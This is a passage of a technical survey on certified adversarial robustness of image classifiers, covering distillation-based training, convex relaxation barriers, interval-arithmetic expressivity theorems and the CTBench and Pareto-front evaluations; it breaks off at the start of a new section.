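AD-CERT certifies 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more images in each row, but CC-Dist classifies 1.4 to 3.7 points more unperturbed images correctly. AD-CERT's verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image instead of 600, which may account for some of its lead in certified accuracy. On MNIST, where earlier methods left little room for improvement, AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 98.53% at ε = 0.1 and 93.98% at ε = 0.3.

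The paper repeated training at 8/255 with three random seeds. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy (spread 0.15), and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% (spread 0.90). AD-CERT's gain of 0.73 points is smaller than the spread among MTL-IBP's runs.

Some of the gain at this radius may come from soft labels themselves rather than from the teacher's robustness. With a normally trained teacher, AD-CERT certified 35.37% of images, compared with 34.80% for CC-IBP in the same set-up, although these figures come from single runs.

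### Features or outputs?

The two papers differ on what the student should imitate. When De Palma replaced the feature term in CC-Dist with a KL term on the outputs, certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 63.65% at 2/255 and from 35.52% to 35.20% at 8/255, and standard accuracy fell too. He suggests that features contain more information than outputs, and that matching them leaves the student free to learn a different last layer.

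The AD-CERT paper reached the opposite conclusion. It trained both methods with the same library, teacher and verifier, and with the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist kept its higher standard accuracy but had a lower certified accuracy throughout:

| Dataset | ε | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, same set-up | CC-Dist, as De Palma reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 64.60% |
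| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 27.88% |

The largest gap, 5.40 percentage points at 2/255, reflects the set-up more than the features. CC-Dist scores almost five points lower there than in De Palma's result. Luck does not explain his higher score, since his six runs averaged 64.43% and varied little. The AD-CERT paper acknowledges that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. It notes that the most important shared settings match De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. At 8/255, the paper reports tests with four teachers, and AD-CERT stayed ahead with each by 0.8 to 1.5 points. It does not report the same test at 2/255.

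The papers also tested different kinds of output distillation. De Palma compared the teacher's outputs with CC-IBP's mixed margins, which include the interval bounds, and kept the ordinary CC-IBP loss. AD-CERT compares the teacher's outputs only with the student's output at the attacked image, and drops the ordinary adversarial loss. De Palma's negative result therefore does not apply directly to AD-CERT.

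An experiment without any interval term gives AD-CERT's approach some support. Students learned from an adversarially trained teacher on CIFAR-10, and the AD-CERT paper measured their empirical robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At radius 2/255, students that matched the teacher's features or outputs did slightly better than the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the teacher reached 42.48%, students that matched its outputs reached 41.64%, and students that matched its features reached only 37.49%. Students that matched its outputs only on unperturbed images lost almost all robustness at this radius, reaching 0.52%.

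Feature distillation thus seems to transfer robustness less well at the larger radius, which fits AD-CERT's consistent lead there. At 2/255, one method certifies slightly more images in the published results, while the other classifies noticeably more unperturbed images correctly. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in the same set-up with each tuned separately.

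## What convex relaxations can and cannot represent

Certified training can succeed only if some network both classifies images well and has bounds tight enough to prove its robustness. Experiments cannot rule out such a network, because a poor result may come from the training procedure. Theorists have therefore studied how tight a relaxation can be on a given network and, separately, whether a different network that computes the same function, or nearly the same, would have exact bounds.

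### The barrier on a given network

Interval bounds, Wong and Kolter's dual, DeepZ and CROWN all relax each ReLU separately, so none of them can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For the two-ReLU network z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the linear program gives a lower bound of 0.5, while the true minimum is 1.5.

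Salman and colleagues computed the barrier itself to see whether practical methods were still far from it, in which case better solvers would have helped. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the best l and u, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows MNIST results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives the true worst-case error as a range where the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

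| Training | ε | Clean error | True worst-case error | Guaranteed error at the barrier | Guaranteed error, Wong and Kolter's dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
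| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first three rows, solving the relaxation exactly lowers the guaranteed error by about ten percentage points, but most of the gap remains. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best possible bound is still at least 27 points too high. For the networks trained on the dual bound, by contrast, the barrier is only 0.32 points above the true error at ε = 0.3.

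Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all the networks. Some of this gap may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

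The barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxations or to branch and bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also overcame it, using a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation depends only on the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, whereas the tighter one accounts for the separate inputs that make up the sum. A fast algorithm based on the tighter relaxation produced a better bound than any possible under the barrier.

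### One function, two networks

The barrier concerns a network whose weights are already fixed. Training can choose the weights, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Consider a ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On the interval from 0 to 2, the ramp takes values from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic on the first network gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1], which is −1 to 2. In the second network, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so subtracting it from 1 gives values between −1 and 1. The outer ReLU sets negative values to 0, which gives the exact range of 0 to 1.

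Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a suitable network always exists if a small error is acceptable. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in that set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the range that interval arithmetic gives for n. If B is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function.

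An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can resist most attacks at 2/255 and still have a certified accuracy near zero. By the theorem, another network computes almost the same function, and plain interval analysis certifies it on every image where the first network is robust by more than a tiny margin. The looseness of intervals therefore does not by itself limit the certified accuracy that networks can achieve.

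### What the construction costs

In the proof, Baader and colleagues build the network explicitly. They cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and give each slice its own subnetwork, which outputs about 1 where f lies above the slice and about 0 where f lies below it. Each subnetwork adds up bumps and clips the sum at 1. A bump equals 1 on one box of a fine grid and drops to 0 just outside it. The full network multiplies each subnetwork's output by δ/2 and adds the results.

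For an input box B, interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for slices well below the minimum of f on B and exactly 0 for slices well above the maximum. The actual outputs of the slices in between range from 0 to 1. Only the few slices next to the minimum and maximum can be imprecise, each by at most its own height.

The problem is the size of the grid, since dividing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into just two intervals gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) simplified the bumps in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. With m inputs, each bump needs 4m + 2 ReLUs instead of 10m − 3, but the number of bumps can still grow exponentially with m. They also extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

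Wang and colleagues then asked whether any efficient construction is possible. They considered the task of finding the minimum and maximum of a network f, with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, to within δ. They proved that this task is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both is always close enough. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. An estimate of the maximum to within δ is therefore above 1/2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

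If f could be efficiently converted into a network with near-exact interval bounds, one pass of interval arithmetic over the whole input space would solve this problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can do this for every network. This is a worst-case result, and certified training does not have to convert arbitrary functions. A useful image classifier may be much easier to represent than a network that encodes a hard formula.

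### Three points that defeat interval arithmetic

The answer changes if δ must be zero. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line: −2 and 2 with the label −1, and 0 with the label +1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1 around each point. But they proved that interval arithmetic cannot certify all these radii for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

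The function 1 − |x| classifies the points correctly and is robust at every radius below 1. It can be written as the ReLU network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the interval from −r to r, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, although the true minimum is 1 − r. Interval analysis can therefore certify the middle point of this network only for radii below 0.5.

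A cleverer network can raise that 0.5, but the proof shows why it can never reach 1:

1. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1, and negative just outside. It is continuous, so it equals 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. A general theorem applies whenever a ReLU network takes the same value y at several inputs. There is then a box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs for which the interval bounds include y.
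3. Here y = 0, so there are numbers a and b strictly between −1 and 1 for which the interval bounds on [a, b] include 0.
4. Some radius below 1 covers [a, b]. The bounds for that radius include 0 too, so they cannot prove that the output is positive.

Mirman and colleagues prove the theorem in step 2 by going through the network one operation at a time. The additions show how interval arithmetic loses precision. The two ReLUs in 1 − |x| output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, as does the centre of the box around them, (0.5, 0.5). No input produces that centre pair, but interval arithmetic includes it even when x ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5.

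This result is compatible with universal approximation. For any fixed radius r below 1, choosing δ smaller than 1 − r in the earlier theorem gives a network that intervals certify at radius r around all three points. Intervals cannot, however, certify every radius up to the decision boundary. A benchmark fixes ε in advance, so the impossibility result does not directly apply to images more than 2ε from any differently labelled image.

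For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is much stricter. Mirman and colleagues placed points 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and required the network to output exactly +1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, no such network can have an interval certificate at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At a radius of 0.1, a tenth of what the spacing allows, 25 points are too many. Yet one hidden layer is always enough for a network to actually be robust on such data. The two results differ because a ReLU that has switched on stays on for all points further along the line. The slopes of these ReLUs largely cancel in the real output, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values. Adding layers helps, unlike adding neurons to the same layer.

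Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but their own evidence for this is thin. Their theorems do not extend to activation functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value, so if the theorems explain the gap, replacing ReLUs with such functions should help. In their preliminary experiments, this replacement made networks no easier to train or certify.

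### Which functions each relaxation can handle exactly

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked the same question about tighter relaxations. They studied continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. A relaxation can express such a function exactly if some finite ReLU network computes it exactly and the relaxation, applied to that network, gives the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box. The table combines their results with earlier ones for intervals and a later one for max(x, y). DeepPoly here always uses the same lower line, either zero or the ReLU's input.

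| Function | Intervals | DeepPoly | Triangle | Several neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, always rising or always falling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any convex function | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any piecewise linear function | No | Open | Open | Yes |
| max(x, y) | No | No | No | Yes |

The result in the first row uses the nested ReLUs from the ramp example. Any increasing function of one input is a sum of increasing ramps. Each ramp is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their interval bounds loses no precision.

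The function |x| shows how interval bounds differ from the other relaxations. For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds place ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) between 0 and 2, although its true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum because its upper edges, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. Its bounds are also exact for −x + 2·ReLU(x), another network that computes |x|. DeepPoly with a lower line of zero is exact only for the first network, because it gives the second a lower bound of −1 instead of 0.

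A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and a network can build each kink from a ReLU that is active either to the left or to the right of it. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. Baader and colleagues found that DeepPoly with a lower bound of zero is exact for only one network of this general form. They suggest that training with the triangle relaxation would therefore have more good networks to choose from, if researchers could overcome the optimisation difficulties that tight relaxations cause.

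### Why max(x, y) defeats the triangle

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. The larger of two numbers, max(x, y), rises with both inputs, so its true range on a box can be read off from two corners. Nevertheless, no finite ReLU network computes it in such a way that triangle bounds are exact on every box. The proof has four steps:

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear in each. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a small box in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
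2. Inside this box, all the ReLUs that switch do so together. A network with a single ReLU, of the form b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y), can replace the whole network there, and its triangle bounds are at least as tight.
3. The values of max(x, y) determine the four numbers. After shifting and rescaling the box to [0, 1]², the only possibility is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. Since x − y ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle's upper edge is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). The true maximum is 1.

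Step 2 makes the result apply to all networks, because near the line x = y the original network can do no better than one ReLU, however many layers it has.

For the network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes max(x, y), the upper bound is too high by half the side of the box, so the error shrinks with the perturbation radius. The universal approximation result for intervals also holds for every tighter relaxation, so some larger network approximates max(x, y) as closely as desired with almost exact bounds.

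### Relaxing many neurons together

At the corner (1, 1), the triangle allows ReLU(x − y) to be 0.5, because it contains no information about y. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of several neurons in one convex set. In this example, the set satisfies ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x is at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. In the two-ReLU network, a joint relaxation likewise limits the sum of the two outputs to at most 2, which gives the true minimum margin of 1.5.

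Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether multi-neuron relaxations are exact on every network given unlimited computation. They studied the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which uses the smallest convex set containing all of the layer's possible input-output pairs. It is exact for networks with one hidden layer, because the output is linear in that layer and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it. With more layers, its error can be arbitrarily large.

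Their proof uses a network with one input x between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer outputs h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x). As x rises, the pair (h₁, h₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

|h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 0.5|

This expression is at least 0.5 everywhere on the bent path. But any convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5), where the expression is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time passes the whole convex set to the next layer, so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. This also increases the true minimum, but Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too.

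Relaxing several adjacent layers together does not remove the problem. Adding enough layers that copy their inputs between the two halves of the network prevents any group of jointly relaxed layers from reaching from one half to the other. Mao and colleagues proved that for any fixed fraction below 100%, a relaxation covering that fraction of the layers still fails on some network. Covering all the layers is exact but amounts to solving the original problem. They call this limit the universal convex barrier. They also extended the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

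### Extra neurons and smaller regions

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make joint relaxations exact. One is to add neurons that leave the network's function unchanged. For any network and any convex input region, they append a few layers that clip each output at its true minimum and maximum. Clipping doesn't change the outputs the network can produce, but it removes the impossible values that the relaxation included. They acknowledge that this is no use as a verification method, because building the clipping layers requires already knowing the true minimum and maximum.

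They also present this result as one that single-neuron relaxations cannot match, but the comparison is uneven because their theorem requires exact bounds on only one chosen region, while the impossibility result for max(x, y) requires them on every box. On one region, clipping the output to its true range makes even interval bounds exact. For example, intervals bound v = y + ReLU(x − y) between 0 and 2 on [0, 1]², and passing v through 1 − ReLU(1 − v) tightens this to exactly 0 to 1. The function max(x, y) is stronger evidence for joint relaxations, because they bound it exactly on every box without clipping.

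The other remedy is to split the input region, as branch and bound does. If every piece stays convex as it passes through the layers, the strongest one-layer relaxation is exact on each piece, and the lowest result is the true minimum. In the example with the bent path, splitting at x = 0 is enough because each half of the path is straight. A search that uses single-neuron relaxations and continues until no neuron is unstable must also split at x = 0.5, where |h₂ − 0.5| has its kink.

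Mao and colleagues proved that the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than such a search and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The advantage is less certain in practice, because a real verifier usually stops long before every neuron is stable, and computing the smallest convex set for a whole layer takes far more work per piece than computing linear bounds.

### From existence to training

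Any positive bound proves robustness, even if it is not exact. The weakness of the MNIST network trained on the dual bound at ε = 0.3 was its clean error of 39.22%, not the looseness of the triangle bounds. The theorems on exactness do not show whether any more accurate network has equally usable bounds.

Universal approximation shows that if an accurate and robust classifier exists, so does a network whose accuracy and robustness a convex relaxation can prove, but it doesn't show that such a network is small enough to store. Baader, Mirman and Vechev point out that if training fails to find one, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. We can't determine from these theorems which is true for a network like CNN7, because none of them relates the number of neurons to the accuracy attainable on photographs.

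Smaller networks might be enough with joint relaxations, and Mao and colleagues suggest using these relaxations in training. So far, researchers in certified training have used them only to verify networks that are already trained. The heavy computation and rough loss surface that held back training with single-neuron relaxations could well be worse with joint ones.

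## How much of the reported progress survives equal tuning

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with results copied from older papers, because rerunning every method takes too much computation. The table lists such results for single ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Each pair gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. "Incomplete" means a relaxation alone produced the certificates.

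| Year | Method | Network | Verification | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear relaxation with random vectors | ResNet | Incomplete | 68.28% / 53.89% | 28.67% / 21.78% |
| 2018 | IBP | Gowal and colleagues' large network | Exact solver, 600 s | 70.16% / 50.02% | 49.49% / 32.04% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | Gowal and colleagues' large network | Incomplete | 71.52% / 53.97% | 45.98% / 33.06% |
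| 2020 | COLT | Another convolutional network | Complete | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.70% / 27.50% |
| 2021 | IBP with a short schedule | CNN7 | Incomplete | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| 2023 | SABR | CNN7 | Complete | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | CNN7 | Complete | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned for CTBench | CNN7 | Complete, 1,000 s | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
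| 2026 | CC-Dist | CNN7 | Complete, 600 s | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | CNN7 | Complete, 1,000 s | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points between 2018 and 2026, and standard accuracy rose by about as much. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by 3.8 points since Gowal and colleagues' 32.04%, and almost three of those points were gained by 2021. The table leaves out the networks from the 2026 verification competition, which compared verifiers, not training methods.

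The verifier changed along with the training methods, which makes the older rows look worse than they should. Mao and colleagues certified the same networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by the CROWN-IBP bound | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
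| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MTL-IBP would look like a total failure if its networks were verified with intervals. The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. When Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and Oval on the same networks, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

### CTBench

Mao and colleagues released CTBench, a code library and benchmark, in 2025 to compare these methods on equal terms. They trained CNN7 with every method, used the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues for every certified method, and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also tuned each method separately, including the older ones. Mao and colleagues say that earlier papers often reported only the best of three trained networks. They therefore fixed one random seed for their main results and reported averages over three seeds separately.

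Rewriting the methods in one library exposed two errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs using a mean and standard deviation estimated from a batch of images. If a batch is too large for memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. In one of the errors, the code estimated the mean and standard deviation from each piece instead of the whole batch, which made the estimates noisier.

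The other error was to switch between two sets of estimates within one training step. The attack and the robust loss used running averages from earlier batches, while the loss on unperturbed images used the current batch. Suppose the running mean is 0.5, the current mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases. An input of 0.7 then becomes 0.2 for the robust loss and −0.1 for the loss on unperturbed images, so the same ReLU is on for one and off for the other. In effect, the two losses are computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues set the estimates once per batch, which let them mix in some loss on unperturbed images. At small radii, this improved both standard and certified accuracy by a large margin.

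They could not separate the effect of these corrections from that of better settings, because the corrections made new settings possible. They give one example, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so nearly all the gain came from tuning. But plain IBP doesn't use adversarial attacks during training, so this example is little evidence of how the corrections affect newer methods.

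Equal treatment reduced the lead of MTL-IBP over plain IBP everywhere, by very different proportions:

| Dataset | ε | Lead in certified accuracy, published figures | Lead in certified accuracy, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.11 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.10 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
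| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose 3.14 points, from 52.85% to 55.99%. Based on the table of verifiers, 1.77 of those points appear to have come from verifying with branch and bound instead of intervals.

At the larger radius, 8/255, MTL-IBP's remaining lead in certified accuracy is 13 test images out of 10,000 (35.41% against 35.28% for IBP). That difference could easily be luck, since over three seeds MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18, and IBP averaged 34.99% with a standard deviation of 0.28. The gap in standard accuracy is much larger, 54.28% against 48.51%, so on this evidence the newer loss mainly improves standard accuracy at this radius.

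CTBench still favored some methods over others. It used loss fusion for CROWN-IBP, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that the method generally does better on CIFAR-10 without it. Mao and colleagues also tuned for certified accuracy and treated standard accuracy as secondary. At 2/255, their SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP networks all have higher certified accuracy than the published ones but lower standard accuracy, so part of the improvement comes from trading standard accuracy for certified accuracy.

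### Why one configuration is not enough

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos address this problem in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a paper that reports one network per method also compares how the researchers chose to balance the two. Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy, De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of both accuracies, and in most other papers the researchers don't say what they maximised.

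Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one. The published MTL-IBP network at 2/255 (80.11% standard, 63.24% certified) and the CTBench one (78.82%, 64.41%) can both be on the same front, because the first has higher standard accuracy and the second has higher certified accuracy.

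To find the front for a method, they search automatically over about a dozen settings, such as the learning rate, the length of the schedule, the training radius and the method's own mixing weight:

1. They train ten networks with random settings and measure both accuracies.
2. They fit a statistical model to each accuracy, which predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
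3. They train the network that they expect to add most to the area under the front, and update the models with the result.
4. They stop after 100 networks, repeat the search with two other random seeds, and merge the three fronts.

The area in step 3 can increase through gains in either accuracy. Networks with accuracies of 80%/60% and 70%/64% cover an area of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.508. Adding a network at 78%/63% would increase this to 0.510, while adding one at 75%/59% would not change it, because the 80%/60% network is better on both.

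Running branch and bound on all 300 networks would take too long, so the search uses incomplete verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues then run α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on the networks that reach the front, leaving out near-duplicates. At 8/255, the incomplete verifiers rank the networks on each front in almost the same order as α,β-CROWN. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation is only 0.33. At this radius, the search also rejects networks if incomplete verifiers certify fewer than 40% of images, so it may miss good MTL-IBP networks that only branch and bound can certify.

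### What the fronts show

The table gives three networks from each front: the two ends and one from the middle. Each pair is again standard and certified accuracy.

| ε | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 77.69% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
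| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

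At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the joint Pareto front of all methods. SABR does best when standard accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. SABR's middle network beats the originally published one by 2.7 points of standard accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy, so the results in the 2023 paper understated how well SABR can perform.

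CROWN-IBP gained even more from the search. Its best certified accuracy of 60.94% is almost four points above CTBench's figure, and its standard accuracy is almost nine points higher. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 9.27 points in the published figures to 7.30 in CTBench and 3.67 after the search. So more than half of the reported advantage over the older method came from unequal tuning and verification, although the search may also have underestimated MTL-IBP's performance.

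At 8/255, each of the four methods has at least one network on the joint front. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP were strongest at high standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, but the differences were modest throughout. One CROWN-IBP network beats SABR's most accurate network in the table on both standard and certified accuracy.

The older methods improved at this radius largely because they were again trained with a large κ, the weight on the loss for unperturbed images. Later reruns of IBP often set κ to zero, and CTBench's search allowed at most 0.3. In the three IBP networks above, κ starts at about 0.7 or higher and stays above 0.4. With such settings, another IBP network on the front reaches 52.59% standard accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for the comparable MTL-IBP network. The gap in standard accuracy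 is therefore 1.6 points, compared with nearly six in CTBench.

SABR may be able to achieve a better result at 8/255 than this search found. The search capped the size of SABR's small box at 0.5 of the full radius, and SABR's best certified network used exactly that maximum. SABR's inventors had used 0.7, as had Mao and colleagues.

### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images and then report accuracy on the same images. If somebody tries 300 configurations and keeps the best, it may have won partly because it happens to suit those images, in which case the reported accuracy is higher than it would be on new ones.

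Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test set in their main comparison so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. To measure the effect of this on CIFAR-10, they repeated the search using a fifth of the training images, set aside for choosing settings, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified networks do on new images.

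The direction of the effect is clear, but it may have more than one cause. Holding out images leaves fewer for training, and if the final networks trained on only the remaining four fifths, the smaller training set alone would lower their accuracy. Nearly everyone tuned on the test set, so the practice probably distorts the absolute figures more than the ranking of methods. It matters most where the methods are a few tenths of a point apart, as they are at 8/255.

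Luck in training is a similar problem because the search trains each configuration only once, so a lucky run can put a configuration on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, the largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they treat differences from earlier results below that size as insignificant. The time limit for verification matters less. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the fronts nearly the same and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

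### Has progress stalled?

At small radii, newer losses keep a clear lead over plain IBP under every comparison, and the published figures partly understated their performance. The clearest case is TinyImageNet at 1/255, where the search raised MTL-IBP's standard accuracy to 39.75% and its certified accuracy to 30.67%, from the 35.97% and 27.73% reported in CTBench. The new certified accuracy is also well above AD-CERT's 28.19% and CC-Dist's 27.88%, although MTL-IBP uses no teacher network.

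That result raises doubts about how much distillation contributes. Kaulen and colleagues did not include the two distillation methods in their search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their middle SABR network (81.96%, 64.11%) is roughly level with CC-Dist (81.55%, 64.60%), which came three years after SABR. Distillation might add as much to a well-tuned loss as it did to the earlier versions, or better tuning might already provide some of the same gain.

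Kaulen and colleagues write that the performance of IBP-based training "has stalled" for larger radii and call the improvements since its invention marginal. At 8/255, their best certified accuracies for IBP and MTL-IBP differ by 0.39 points, less than their threshold of 0.5. The gap is also small on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where a well-tuned IBP network is certified on 94.00% of test images, two more images than AD-CERT.

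"Stalled" may be slightly too strong. AD-CERT's three-seed average at 8/255 in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* is 0.79 points above CTBench's average for IBP, which is more than either method's spread. Kaulen and colleagues also trained with batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, even though their preliminary tests suggested that larger batches hurt certified training. Standard accuracy has also improved somewhat. At 8/255, the middle CROWN-IBP network beats Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network by 5.6 points of standard accuracy and 1.7 points of certified accuracy.

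The stall concerns ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, and this evidence does not establish a limit on what is achievable on the task itself. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, about 4.5 points higher than any ReLU network in these comparisons, with a standard accuracy of 54.84%.

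## Why certified networks lag in accuracy on CIFAR-10

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the leading certified ReLU networks misclassify almost half of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. A normally trained network with the same architecture misclassifies fewer than one in ten. Part of this gap comes from making the network robust, which also lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, and the rest comes from making that robustness provable.

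### What verifiability costs

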